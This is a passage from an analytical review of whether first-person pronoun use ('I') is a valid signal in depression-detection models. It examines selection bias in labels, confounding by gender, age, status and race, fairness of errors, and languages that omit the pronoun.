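Kim, Imieye and Yin (2025), in *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, changed the text far more drastically by having GPT-4o describe each writer's mental state in one or two sentences. They then trained classifiers on embeddings of these descriptions. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on embeddings of the original posts together with LIWC features, which included pronoun use.

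Logistic regression separated depressed from non-depressed posts with 93% accuracy using the summaries and 89% using the original posts and LIWC. A random forest was only one percentage point more accurate with the summaries. GPT-4o reached 96% when it classified the posts directly without any training examples.

The summaries almost certainly lose the writer's first person, because Kim and colleagues prompted the model to describe "the user's mental state" without quoting the post. A post that begins "I can't forgive myself" would probably become something like "The user expresses guilt", which contains no "I". This is an inference from the prompt, since Kim and colleagues print no example summaries. If it is right, classifiers can do well without the pronouns once a language model has interpreted the post. GPT-4o still read the original post, including the "I", and may have used it.

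The comparison may also exaggerate how well any of these methods detects depression. All the non-depressed posts came from one dataset, AITA, named after a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. These posts averaged 386 words, compared with averages of 95 to 253 in the depression datasets, so a classifier could score well by recognising the forum rather than signs of depression.

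### Labels that select people who write about themselves

The same problem affects pronouns more directly when researchers identify depressed people by searching for "I was diagnosed with depression", because the search finds only people who write about themselves.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose depression does not affect pronoun use. Half of all users write mostly about themselves, and 8% of their words are first-person singular pronouns. The other half write about news and hobbies, and their share is 4%. If depressed people in the first half are ten times as likely to announce a diagnosis, they make up ten of every eleven people in the "depressed" group. That group then averages 7.6%, while randomly chosen users average 6%. The gap of 1.6 percentage points comes entirely from who announces a diagnosis, yet it is about three times the half-point difference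 in the earlier worked example.

The eRisk organisers removed mentions of a diagnosis from the posts. This stops a model from finding the sentence that produced the label, but it doesn't change who is in the depression group. The choice of comparison group can worsen this problem. AlSagri and Ykhlef accepted users as non-depressed only if they had never posted a word containing "depress", which also excludes healthy people who discuss depression. The eRisk comparison group is better in this respect because it includes some people who were active in a depression forum without reporting a diagnosis.

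None of these studies measured how much of the pronoun difference the selection creates. *Decoding Linguistic Nuances* offers an indirect check, because it varied the comparison group. BERT was 99.3% accurate when the other posts came from forums about cooking and healthy food, and 95.9% accurate when they were personal stories with first-person pronouns. The error rate was almost six times as high when both groups wrote about themselves. Recipes and personal stories also differ in many other ways, so the share of this increase due to pronouns is unknown.

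Labels based on forums have the same weakness, which may explain a result for anxiety. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* trained a logistic regression on thirteen features of 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from two general forums, r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. The rate of first-person singular pronouns had by far the largest weight, at 4.11. With the other features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in this rate multiplies the odds of the label "anxious" by e^4.11, or about 61. The raw count of these pronouns had a weight of only 0.52, probably because it overlaps with the rate.

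The model reached an F1 of 0.893 with all thirteen features, 0.870 with only the two pronoun features, and 0.786 with only the six sentiment features. The pronoun features were nearly sufficient on their own, but the study did not test the other eleven features without them, so it is unclear whether the pronoun features were necessary.

These figures are too high to reflect anxiety alone. Classifying 87% of posts correctly from one normally distributed feature would require the two groups to differ by more than two standard deviations, but the pooled studies of depression imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stade and colleagues analysed interviews in which everyone answered the same questions, and found almost no association between anxiety and first-person singular use once they held depression constant. A more likely reason for the gap between the groups is that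 people describe their own problems in an anxiety forum and ask strangers questions in r/AskReddit.

The anxiety study masked words such as "panic" and "worried" to try to rule out shortcuts, and F1 fell only to 0.887. But masking those words does not remove the difference between describing oneself and asking a question. The study also compared 35 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, 17 of them with people who had high depression scores. These people used the first-person singular more than the others did, but the difference was not significant.

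If part of the anxiety result is real, it is a further sign that "I" is not specific to depression. Richer features do not guarantee a clear distinction between disorders either. Kim and colleagues tested models on distinguishing depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The best model was right 65% of the time, and most tended to confuse depression with anxiety.

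## How pronouns carry gender and other group differences into predictions

A classifier that gives "I" a positive weight will produce higher depression estimates for any group that uses the word more, even if the group is no more depressed than others. Researchers have found that average first-person singular use differs by gender, age and social rank. Some of these differences are at least as large as the difference between people with and without depression.

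### Differences by gender, age and status

The broadest evidence on gender comes from Newman, Groom and colleagues (2008), in *Gender Differences in Language Use*. They ran more than 14,000 texts from 70 studies through LIWC and found gender differences in 35 word categories, most of them small (d of 0.20 or less). Women used more words about psychological and social processes, while men used more articles and referred more to objects and impersonal topics. The differences seemed larger when people had more freedom in how they wrote, as they do in social media posts and open survey answers.

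Three later studies give figures specifically for first-person singular use. *Too good to be true?* (2020) analysed stream-of-consciousness writing and abusive writing. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* compared 4,988 female and 881 male users of krisenchat, the German counselling service for young people. *Using Syntactic and Semantic Context to Explore Psychodemographic Differences in Self-reference* (Rouhizadeh, Ungar and colleagues, 2016) analysed 309 million words of status updates by 74,867 Facebook users.

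| Study | Kind of text | How much more women use the first-person singular (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rouhizadeh and colleagues | Facebook status updates | about 0.11 |
| *Too good to be true?* | Stream of consciousness | 0.28 |
| *Too good to be true?* | Abusive writing | 0.31 |
| *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences* | Counselling chats | about 0.37 |

The Facebook figure is converted from an age-adjusted regression coefficient. The chat figure comes from the published averages, 11.71% of words for female users and 10.81% for male users, with standard deviations of about 2.5 points. Users whom counsellors recorded as "diverse", which included nonbinary users and those unsure of their gender, averaged 11.79%. For comparison, the pooled correlation of 0.13 between first-person singular use and depression corresponds to a d of about 0.26.

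In the same chats, the gender gap in first-person singular use is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13, while the correlation with depression was only 0.08. The second figure may be too low because the counsellors were trained volunteers who noted symptoms during the conversation and used no questionnaire. Even so, a high rate of "I" in these chats was at least as good an indicator of the user's gender as of depression.

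Pronoun use also varies with age. The New Republic's *Facebook Study* describes research by Pennebaker and Stone (2003), who analysed texts from interviews with more than 3,000 people aged 8 to 85. Older people used fewer first-person singular pronouns and more plural ones. Comparing old and young people at one time cannot separate ageing from differences between generations, but Pennebaker and Stone also followed ten well-known authors through their careers. Six of them, including George Eliot and Yeats, used the first-person singular less as they aged, though ten authors are too few to settle the question.

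In Rouhizadeh and colleagues' study of Facebook users, first-person singular use correlated with age at −0.17 after adjustment for gender. It correlated with depression scores, based on seven items of a personality questionnaire, at only 0.06 after adjustment for age and gender. (This figure has a minus sign in one line of the paper, but not in the table or the rest of the text.) The users' ages had a standard deviation of roughly nine years, judging by the size of the prediction errors. If the decline with age is steady, people 20 years apart differ on average by almost 0.4 standard deviations in how often they say "I". A program that doesn't adjust for age could easily overestimate depression in younger users.

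Unlike age and gender, social rank can change from one conversation to the next. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) reports five studies in which people of higher rank focused more on others and less on themselves than people of lower rank did. According to The American Scholar's *The Powerless I*, one study used real emails, such as those between a student and a professor, and in other cases the researchers manipulated status. People with higher status used "I", "my" and "me" less in both kinds of study. The result with manipulated status suggests that status itself affects pronoun use, and that the finding doesn't just reflect the kind of people who reach high positions.

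The same person may therefore say "I" more when writing to a manager than to a junior colleague, without any change in mood. In the primary care recordings described earlier, patients used more first-person singular pronouns than their doctors, which fits this pattern, but patients are also there to talk about themselves. There is less evidence on rank than on gender. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes the published research on power and word use as only initial evidence.

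These gaps can vary with genre, occupation and audience. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of research on identifying writers by their style, cites work in which some function-word patterns attributed to gender turned out to reflect genre conventions. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a collection of texts in which the features that had predicted gender no longer did so once researchers controlled for occupation. It also cites a finding that speakers use more gender-specific language when talking to someone of their own gender. A developer who measures the gender gap in diaries therefore can't assume it will be the same in work emails or in chats with a counsellor.

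### How a level difference produces unequal errors

The effect on predictions is easiest to see in a simple model of first-person singular use, measured as a percentage of words:

use = a + b(depressed) + c(woman) + noise

"Depressed" is 1 for people with depression and 0 for others, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The starting level a is the average for men without depression, b is the increase associated with depression, and c is the difference between women and men. The noise covers all other differences between people, including personality and subject matter.

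In the earlier example, a was 5.0, b was 0.5 and the standard deviation was 2. Suppose c is also 0.5, so that gender and depression each make a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The program flags everyone whose use is above 7%.

| Group | Average use | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Men without depression | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Women without depression | 5.5% | 22.7% |
| Men with depression | 5.5% | 22.7% |
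| Women with depression | 6.0% | 30.9% |

The program is as likely to flag a woman without depression as a man with it, because the two groups' pronoun use has the same average and the same spread. If the gender gap were as large as the one in the counselling chats (d = 0.37), the program would flag 26% of women without depression and 23% of men with it.

The program fails equalised odds because women have both higher true positive rates and higher false positive rates. A stricter threshold makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. At a threshold of 7%, a woman without depression is 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as a man without it. At 9%, the false positive rates are 4.0% for women and 2.3% for men, so she is almost 1.8 times as likely to be flagged.

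Collecting more text from each person does not remove the problem either, because it makes the effects of both gender and depression clearer. If the standard deviation fell from 2 to 1.5, the program would wrongly flag 15.9% of women and 9.1% of men.

Whether the program treats women worse depends partly on the measure used. Suppose that 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men are depressed, the rates in a national survey of American adults from 2013 to 2016. With the threshold at 7%, the program would find 32 of the 104 depressed women in a group of 1,000 women and wrongly flag 203 others. Among 1,000 men, it would find 12 of the 55 who are depressed and wrongly flag 150. Healthy women would be wrongly flagged more often than healthy men, but about 14% of the flagged women would be depressed, compared with 8% of the flagged men, because depression is more common among women.

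This example assumes that depression raises first-person singular pronoun use by the same amount in both genders. If the slope b also differed between groups, the errors would follow a different pattern.

### The stress survey

The stress survey by Aguirre and colleagues, who kept the pronouns in the text, can also be used to compare errors between groups. Respondents described their biggest source of stress and how they had dealt with it, and many answered more than once. Women wrote 71% of the 2,607 answers and men 25%. White respondents wrote about two thirds, while Latinx, Asian American and Black respondents each wrote around a tenth.

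The labels came from the QIDS-SR, a 16-item symptom questionnaire. By its cut-offs, 39% of the answers came from people without notable symptoms, 20% from people with minor symptoms and 41% from people with major ones. The main task was to separate the first group from the other two.

In the vocabulary comparison, the contraction fragments "'m", "n't" and "'ve" were more typical of women's answers, as were the first-person words mentioned earlier. Both results fit the other evidence on gender. *Too good to be true?* found that women used more apostrophes (d = 0.28 in one kind of text and 0.26 in the other). But the survey is weak evidence for these differences because of how the comparison works.

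To keep rare words from producing extreme results, the method adds word counts from a large reference collection of American English to each group's own counts. This can make a word look more typical of whichever group wrote more. Suppose women write 74,000 words and men 26,000, "I" makes up 8% of the words of both, and the reference collection has a million words, of which 2% are "I". After the addition, "I" makes up 2.41% of the women's total and 2.15% of the men's. It looks like a women's word only because the women's larger sample moves their combined rate further from the reference collection's 2%.

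The published results look as if this happened. In all seven of the appendix's comparisons between gender, racial or ethnic groups, "'m" is more typical of the group with more answers. First-person pronouns are a listed category in six of the comparisons, always for the group with more answers. Some results are also implausibly large. Taken literally, the figure for "'m" means that its odds were 84 times as high in women's answers as in men's. "Covid" is also near the top of the women's list, and the reference collection predates the pandemic.

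Women's higher rate of symptoms may also have contributed to the gender difference. The appendix gives rates of 59% for women and 49% for men before the pandemic, and 84% and 78% during it. These rates cannot all be right, because they imply a higher overall rate than the 61% in the paper's own count of labels, but other research also finds a higher rate among women.

Aguirre and colleagues expanded contractions for the word-count models, so "I'm" became "I am". These models therefore included "I" as a feature, but not the fragments from the vocabulary comparison. The next table gives each model's macro F1 on the test answers and a measure of how unequally it treated groups defined by gender, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The researchers compared how often each model flagged each group, looking separately at people with and without symptoms. The table shows the largest ratio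 between any two groups, which would be 1 if the model met equalised odds.

| Model | Macro F1, test | Largest ratio, validation | Largest ratio, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.55 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SGD classifier (also linear) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.61 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| MentalBERT | 0.62 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Aguirre and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that more accurate models tend to be less fair. Logistic regression had the most equal errors on the validation answers, which the researchers used to choose settings, but the least equal errors on the test answers. The test set held only about 260 answers, of which perhaps 25 came from Asian Americans. The measure divides these further by gender and by symptoms, so some rates must be based on only a few answers, and one or two different predictions could change the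 largest ratio considerably. The validation results are probably more reliable because they come from about nine times as many answers.

The models' errors were unequal across groups, but the survey does not show that pronouns caused this, because Aguirre and colleagues never trained a model without pronouns for comparison. The models did best for Latinx respondents and worst for Asian American respondents, a larger gap than the one between women and men.

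A more obvious explanation for that gap is the topics people wrote about. Words such as "suicidal" and "mood" were more typical of Latinx answers, while "schoolwork", "deadlines" and "managing" were more typical of Asian American ones. The two groups were similar in size, so the problem with the reference collection should matter less here. Mentions of suicidal thoughts give a model stronger evidence of depression than mentions of deadlines do. The researchers likewise suggest that some groups' sources of stress may be more closely related to depression than others'. The groups also differed in how many people had symptoms, which can change F1 even if a model's true and false positive rates are the same.

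Researchers could measure what the pronouns contribute by training each model twice on the same answers, once with first-person words and once without, and comparing how the true and false positive rates change for women and men. They would need far more than 260 test answers.

### Whether "I" is only a proxy for gender

Women are depressed more often than men and also say "I" more often, so "I" may predict depression only because it indicates that the writer is probably a woman. It would then be a proxy, a feature that gives a model information about an attribute it was not given.

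We can test this in the worked example by setting b to zero, so that depression has no effect on pronoun use and only the gender difference remains. If half the population are women, and 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men have depression, then women make up about 65% of people with depression and 49% of people without it, a gap of 17 percentage points. Because women's pronoun use is half a point higher than men's, the depressed group's average is only 0.08 points higher (0.17 × 0.5). The assumed effect of depression itself was 0.5 points, six times as much.

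The same result can be expressed as a correlation. If gender is the only link between depression and pronoun use, their correlation is the product of two others:

correlation of gender with pronoun use × correlation of gender with depression = 0.12 × 0.09 ≈ 0.01

The first figure follows from a gender gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the second from the two rates of depression. Studies that correlate pronouns with symptom scores rather than a yes-or-no diagnosis would find a slightly larger value, about 0.02 if the scores are normally distributed. The pooled correlation in such studies is 0.13, so this gender difference cannot explain it. Even if women and men differed in their use of "I" by one standard deviation, nearly three times the gap in the counselling chats, the product would be only 0.04.

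Age is also unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.13 between depression and first-person singular use. Age correlates with first-person singular use at −0.17, so it would have to correlate with depression at about −0.76 to produce that result.

Studies that adjust for these attributes are consistent with the calculation. On Facebook, the correlation between first-person singular use and depression was still 0.06 after adjustment for age and gender. In the interviews with Philadelphia adults that Stade and colleagues analysed, the adjusted coefficient for depression was 0.24. In the counselling chats, each additional percentage point of first-person singular pronouns was associated with 5% higher odds of psychiatric symptoms, after adjustment for gender, age and six other types of words.

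Women's higher rate of depression also explains little of their greater use of "I", although the chat study describes the two as consistent. If depression adds half a point to a person's use of "I" and is 4.9 percentage points more common in women, it raises women's average by only about 0.02 points relative to men's. The gap in the chats was 0.90 points. Even if depression were 20 percentage points more common among the female users, it would account for only 0.1 points of that gap.

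The word "I" has its own association with depression, and women and men differ in how often they say it for other reasons. The unequal errors in the worked example arise because a real signal of depression has a different baseline in each group, and they don't depend on "I" being a proxy for gender.

### Why many function words make the problem larger

A single pronoun says little about gender. Rouhizadeh and colleagues tried to predict gender from the rate of first-person singular pronouns alone and got an AUROC of 0.512, barely better than guessing. But a classifier may have hundreds of words to work with, and many weak clues can add up to a strong one. If the clues are unrelated to one another, their combined d is:

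combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

If women and men differ by 0.28 standard deviations in their use of each of ten independent words, the combined difference (d) is 0.28 × √10, or about 0.89. With equal numbers of women and men, a program could guess a writer's gender correctly 56% of the time from one such word and 67% from all ten. Real function words carry overlapping information, so each adds less, but there are far more than ten. *Too good to be true?* predicted gender from parts of speech, such as pronouns, verbs and articles, with 64% accuracy in stream-of-consciousness writing and 70% in abusive writing.

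The words around a pronoun can reveal the writer's gender even when men and women use the same pronoun. When Rouhizadeh and colleagues took into account whether the pronoun was the subject or object of a verb, the AUROC for gender rose from 0.512 to 0.589. Adding the type of verb and its emotional tone raised it to 0.695. Women were more likely to write "I" with verbs such as "love", "enjoy" and "admire", and men with verbs such as "kick" and "shoot". Some languages mark gender more explicitly. In French, an adjective after "je suis" ("I am") often has a different ending for a woman than for a man, and *Computational Sociolinguistics* cites a study that used such phrases to improve gender classification.

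The extra context reduced the error in predicting age by 13%, but the error in predicting depression scores by only 1%. A neural model that processes "I" in context can therefore pick up much more information about the writer's demographics but little more about depression. Whether it uses the demographic information depends on the training labels.

Suppose the ten words have nothing to do with depression, and a model combines them into one score. In the population where 10.4% of women and 5.5% of men are depressed, the depressed group still averages about 0.15 standard deviations higher on this score, because more of its members are women. Depression itself raises the use of "I" by a quarter of a standard deviation, so the gap due to gender is over half as large. A model fitted to enough data would give the ten words some weight, and women would get higher depression estimates because they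 use these words the way women typically do.

An unbalanced training set makes this much worse. Suppose 80% of the depressed writers are women, compared with 40% of the comparison group. The two groups differ by 0.35 standard deviations on the ten-word score (0.4 × 0.89), so words that carry no information about depression separate them better than depression's real effect on "I" does. The pronoun also looks more useful than it is, because the gap in first-person singular use grows from 0.5 to 0.7 points. The model may do well on test data with the same imbalance, and its reliance on gender will go unnoticed until the model is used on other people.

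A model can use gender as a shortcut only if the share of women differs between users with and without symptoms. A mostly female dataset does not by itself create this shortcut, even one like krisenchat's, where about 83% of users with a recorded gender were female. But it causes another problem, because developers will tend to choose a threshold that suits women. If they raised the threshold in the worked example to 7.5% because that wrongly flags only 15.9% of women, the model would find 22.7% of depressed women but only 15.9% of depressed men.

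Deleting pronouns would not stop a model from predicting the writer's gender. Authorship researchers sometimes remove personal pronouns to reduce the influence of genre and topic, according to *Authorship identification under domain shift*, but many other differences in word use remain. In the abusive texts of *Too good to be true?*, women used more verbs (d = 0.51) and men more articles (d = 0.31). Some stop lists remove articles as well, but no ordinary stop list removes most verbs. NLTK's stop list also leaves in the fragment "'m", as the earlier example showed, and women may well write it more often. A model trained on the remaining words could lose the depression signal in "I" and still predict gender.

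### What matching by gender changes

Researchers can remove the shortcut by matching each depressed person with a comparison person of the same gender. If 80% of the depressed writers are women, 80% of the comparison group will be too. Gender then no longer predicts the label, and the ten-word score has the same average in both groups. Any weight a model gives those words comes from chance patterns in the sample. The gap in first-person singular use also falls back from 0.7 to 0.5 points, the part due to depression.

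Matching does not remove the level difference. The model still learns, correctly, that people with depression say "I" more than others of the same gender, so it gives the pronoun a positive weight. When it applies that weight to new people, women start half a point higher than men. With the threshold at 7%, the four rates in the worked example remain 15.9%, 22.7%, 22.7% and 30.9%. To change them, developers would have to take gender into account when they make the prediction, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each gender.

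Matching also discards some real information. In the population described above, women are almost twice as likely as men to be depressed, but a model trained on matched groups cannot learn this from its labels. Its probabilities may therefore be too low for women or too high for men, even after developers adjust them to the overall rate of depression.

Matching controls only for the attributes researchers match on. A comparison group with the same share of women as the depressed group may still be ten years older on average, which would make "I" look more closely related to depression than it is. Age is worth matching too, since on Facebook it correlated almost three times as strongly with first-person singular use as depression did. Rank is harder to match because it depends on whom a person is writing to, which datasets of posts and survey answers rarely record.

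## Where the link between "I" and depression differs by race and language

Women say "I" more often than men, but its link to depression seems about as strong in women as in men. In other groups the link itself can differ, and setting a separate threshold for each group does not solve that problem. Among American Facebook users, researchers found that use of "I" rose with depression in White people but not in Black people. Most studies in Turkish, Romanian, Chinese and Korean, whose speakers often leave out the word for "I", have found a weak link or none.

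### Parallel lines and flat lines

On a graph of first-person singular use against depression scores, two groups with a level difference have parallel lines at different heights, and two groups with a slope difference have lines of different steepness. One group's line can even be flat, which means that people in that group say "I" equally often whatever their depression score.

In the earlier worked example, people without depression averaged 5.0% and people with it 5.5%, and the program flagged everyone above 7%. If a second group averages 5.5% with the same spread, whether or not its members are depressed, the program flags 22.7% of both its depressed and non-depressed members. Raising this group's threshold to 7.5% cuts its false positive rate to 15.9%, the same as in the first group. But its true positive rate also falls to 15.9%, compared with 22.7% in the first group.

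If groups differed only in how often they use "I", developers could set a separate threshold for each group so that the program flags the same share of depressed people, and the same share of non-depressed people, in every group. This doesn't work for a group in which use of "I" stays the same regardless of depression. Any threshold would flag its depressed and non-depressed members equally often, so the program needs some other information to tell them apart.

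### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested directly for a slope difference in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. They recruited Americans who filled in the PHQ-9, stated their race and shared their Facebook status updates. After dropping people who had written fewer than 300 words, they had 2,121 participants, only 438 of them Black. They then matched Black and White participants by gender and five age bands, which left 434 in each group. Of these 868 people, 76% were women, the average age was 38, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4, which is in the mild range.

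The two groups had written similar amounts, with a median of about 14,300 words for White participants and 12,600 for Black participants.

Across all 868 people, those with higher depression scores used more first-person singular pronouns and fewer plural ones such as "we". The researchers then fitted a regression of this form, adjusted for age and gender:

first-person singular use = a + b × depression + c × Black + e × (depression × Black)

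"Black" is 1 for Black participants and 0 for White participants, so the slope is b for White participants and b + e for Black participants. If the groups differed only in level, e would be zero, but it was significantly different from zero. First-person singular use rose with depression among White participants but did not vary with depression among Black participants.

Black participants also used "I" more overall. Otto (2024), in *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models analyzing language*, a university news report on the study, notes that this included participants who did not report depression. As with women, this would raise a program's estimates of depression for Black users, but "I" would not help identify which of them are depressed. Rai and colleagues also checked whether Black participants' use of "I" varied too little to track depression, but it varied by a similar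 amount in both groups.

The paper graphs the two slopes without giving their values, but the sample size allows a rough estimate of how far apart they are. Two correlations from groups of 434 people each have to differ by about 0.13 to be significantly different, so the gap between the groups was probably about as large as the pooled correlation of 0.13. It is less certain that the association among Black participants is exactly zero. An estimate of zero from 434 people is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.09, and Rouhizadeh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 among Facebook users in general.

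Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) found in an exploratory analysis of Twitter data that the combined use of "I" and "we" was unrelated to depression in people of colour.

Rai and colleagues also used a topic model and found that the link between some topics and depression differed by race. They examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and were more common in the posts of people with higher depression scores. For five of them, the association held only among White participants. These topics concerned not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, despair, and feeling anxious and misunderstood. The researchers found no significant difference by race for the other 18, so some negative language may be related to depression in both groups.

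### Models trained on each group's posts

Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict depression scores, some only on White participants' posts and others only on Black participants' posts. They tested each model on people from both groups whose posts were not in its training data. One version was a linear regression on words and short phrases, 102 LIWC categories and 2,000 topics. The other used BERT's representations of the text. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

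| Features | Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, LIWC and topics | White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words, LIWC and topics | Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT | White participants | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT | Black participants | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The best model accounted for about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores but less than 2% in Black participants' scores. With 434 people in each group, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

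A common explanation for gaps like this, that developers train their models mostly on White people's text, does not fully account for this one. The model trained on Black participants reached 0.13 when predicting Black participants' scores, no better than the model trained on White participants. The two training sets were equally large, so if underrepresentation were the only problem, the first model should have done about as well on Black participants as the second did on White participants.

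This rules out a shortage of Black users' posts relative to White users' posts, but there may still have been too few. If depression affects Black users' language in weaker or more varied ways, a model would need data from more people to learn the pattern. Sunny Rai, the lead author, mentions this possibility in Otto's report.

Gupta, in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, goes too far in writing that the program found no linguistic patterns even when the team trained it on Black participants' posts. The word-based model trained on those posts predicted White participants' scores with a correlation of 0.20, which would be very unlikely if Black participants' posts had been unrelated to their own scores. However, some of what the model learned may have been age and gender, which it can pick up from word use. Matching made the two groups similar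 in both, but people within each group still differed.

The researchers were surprised that this model did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13). That difference could easily be chance.

### What could explain the difference

Rai and colleagues suggest that Black and European Americans may think about themselves differently. According to research they cite, European Americans tend to see a person mainly as a separate individual (an independent model of the self), while Black Americans have a dual model that combines independence with a strong sense of connection to others. A depressed person with a dual model might think about family and community as well as themselves, and so might not say "I" more often.

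This explanation fits the flat line but not its height. If Black participants thought of themselves less as separate individuals, we might expect them to say "I" less than White participants, but they said it more. The study did not measure how participants saw themselves, and a questionnaire would test the explanation. If it is right, White people with a strong sense of connection to others should also have a flatter line, and race should matter less once researchers control for the answers.

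Researchers in the same study could ask participants how much they dwell on themselves. Rai and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on whether self-focused attention contributes to depression in Black people. But they measured pronoun use rather than attention, and depressed Black people may dwell on themselves as much as depressed White people do without saying "I" more in their posts.

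Stigma could also hide the link between "I" and depression. Rai suggests in Otto's report that Black people may not show signs of depression on social media because they expect others to judge them. People who avoid posting about feeling worthless also avoid many sentences that would contain "I". If stigma is hiding the link, it should appear among Black people in private settings, such as diaries, therapy or conversations with a doctor. Rai told Gupta that researchers need to repeat the study outside a public space.

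*Fabla*, the diary study described earlier, collected both spoken and typed diaries, an approach researchers could use to compare settings. The link between first-person pronouns and depression did not differ significantly between the two, but the study had only 73 participants. Also detecting a difference between Black and White participants would take many hundreds of people.

There is some evidence from speech, though it concerns loneliness rather than depression. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech* (2026) found that lonelier people in one racial subgroup referred to themselves more (r = 0.18), but that no LIWC category was significantly associated with high loneliness among Black participants. This resembles the Facebook result and suggests that public posting may not be the whole explanation. However, a significant association in one subgroup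 but not in another does not establish that the subgroups differ.

Another possibility is that PHQ-9 scores mean different things in the two groups. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist who did not work on the Facebook study, told Gupta that depression questionnaires may work poorly for some populations, such as Black men. A model trained to predict a poor measure would then look worse than it is. But Black men made up only about a quarter of the Black participants.

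Rai and colleagues anticipated this objection. They cite two studies, one of American students and one of American adults, that found measurement invariance for the PHQ-9 across racial groups, meaning that equally depressed people tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* (Shaff, Kahn and Wilcox, 2024) also found measurement invariance among 1,012 multiracial Americans, between those with and without a White background, but did not compare Black people with White people.

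Tests of invariance examine how a questionnaire's items relate to one another, not whether the total agrees with a clinician's judgement. They could miss one group under-reporting every symptom to the same degree, but that would not weaken a correlation. For the questionnaire to explain the drop in correlation from 0.39 to 0.13, PHQ-9 scores would have to correlate with actual depression only a third as strongly in Black participants as in White participants, which is hard to reconcile with the invariance studies. Researchers could settle the matter with diagnostic interviews in both groups.

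A narrower range of depression scores among Black participants would also lower the correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To explain all of it, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be only about a third of White participants'.

Depression may also affect Black people's language in ways the study did not measure. Rai and colleagues mention tone of voice, speech rate and other types of words. The models had access to participants' own words and phrases as well as ready-made categories, so they should have had some chance of finding a common written sign, but 434 people may be too few for them to learn a rare one. In the loneliness study, no LIWC category was associated with loneliness among Black participants, but two topics were, Africa (r = 0.21) and lifestyle (r = 0.25). A study that recorded speech from a much larger Black sample could test both voice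 and vocabulary.

Finally, Black and White participants may also have differed in income, education, where they lived and what they used Facebook for. Rai and colleagues write that their matched design rules out other variables, but they matched participants only on age and gender. Matching on the first four as well would show how much of the slope difference remains.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Tuck and colleagues cite the Facebook study as a reason for caution about their own results, since almost half of their students were not White. Only 46 of the 457 students were Black, and 22 of those wrote about a sad event, far too few to estimate a separate slope. The slope difference therefore rests mainly on one study, which is enough reason to test a model separately on Black users but not to conclude that "I" is never a sign of depression in Black people.

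### Languages that leave out "I"

English usually requires the word "I" when the speaker is the subject of a sentence. Many other languages let speakers omit it, and some of them express it in the verb ending. The table gives a natural way to say "I can't sleep" in six languages.

| Language | Sentence | What identifies the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| English | I can't sleep | the pronoun "I" |
| Spanish | no puedo dormir | the ending -o in "puedo" |
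| Romanian | nu pot să dorm | the verb forms "pot" and "dorm" |
| Turkish | uyuyamıyorum | the ending -um |
| Chinese | shuì bu zháo | only the context |
| Korean | jami an wayo | only the context |

In Turkish, "I can't sleep" is a single word, "uyuyamıyorum". The ending "-um" means "I", and without it the word means "he or she can't sleep". Turkish speakers can add the pronoun "ben", but they often do so for emphasis or contrast, as in "*I* can't sleep, but she can". A count of "ben" may therefore measure how often people contrast themselves with others more than how often they talk about themselves.

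Preprocessing also has different effects in these languages. A stop list that includes "ben" leaves "uyuyamıyorum" intact, so the word keeps its first-person ending. A program that reduces words to their stems would remove that ending, even if the researcher chose to keep all the pronouns.

Rates are not comparable between languages either. In the Turkish example, the only word refers to the speaker, compared with one of the three words in English. If a program counts only separate pronouns, the Turkish rate falls to zero.

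### Turkish and Romanian

*Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* dealt with this problem by counting 2,647 first-person verb forms as well as "ben" and related words. The participants were 445 patients aged 10 to 18 at three psychiatric clinics in Turkey. They completed 24 sentences that began with phrases such as "My mother…" and "I wish I…" and filled in a depression questionnaire for children. Separate pronouns made up only 0.38% of their words, and 78% of the participants used none, so a count of pronouns alone would have been almost useless.

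Even with the verb forms included, first-person singular use had almost no correlation with depression (r = −0.01). With 411 people in the analysis, the plausible range for the correlation is about −0.11 to 0.09. This excludes the pooled correlation of 0.13 found mostly in English, but a weaker association remains possible.

As a basic check of their measure, the researchers confirmed that it was higher when the adolescents completed sentences about themselves (18.7%) than when they wrote about their families (14.3%). The measure did not cover the possessive endings that Turkish adds to nouns, as in "annem" ("my mother"), but this may matter little, since "my" was not associated with depression in the six-lab study.

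The task may have influenced this result more than the language did. Some of the printed phrases were already in the first person, and the researchers rightly excluded the printed words from the count. The phrases also determined what the adolescents wrote about, which removes one way depression might raise first-person use. The same task in English might also show no link between first-person use and depression.

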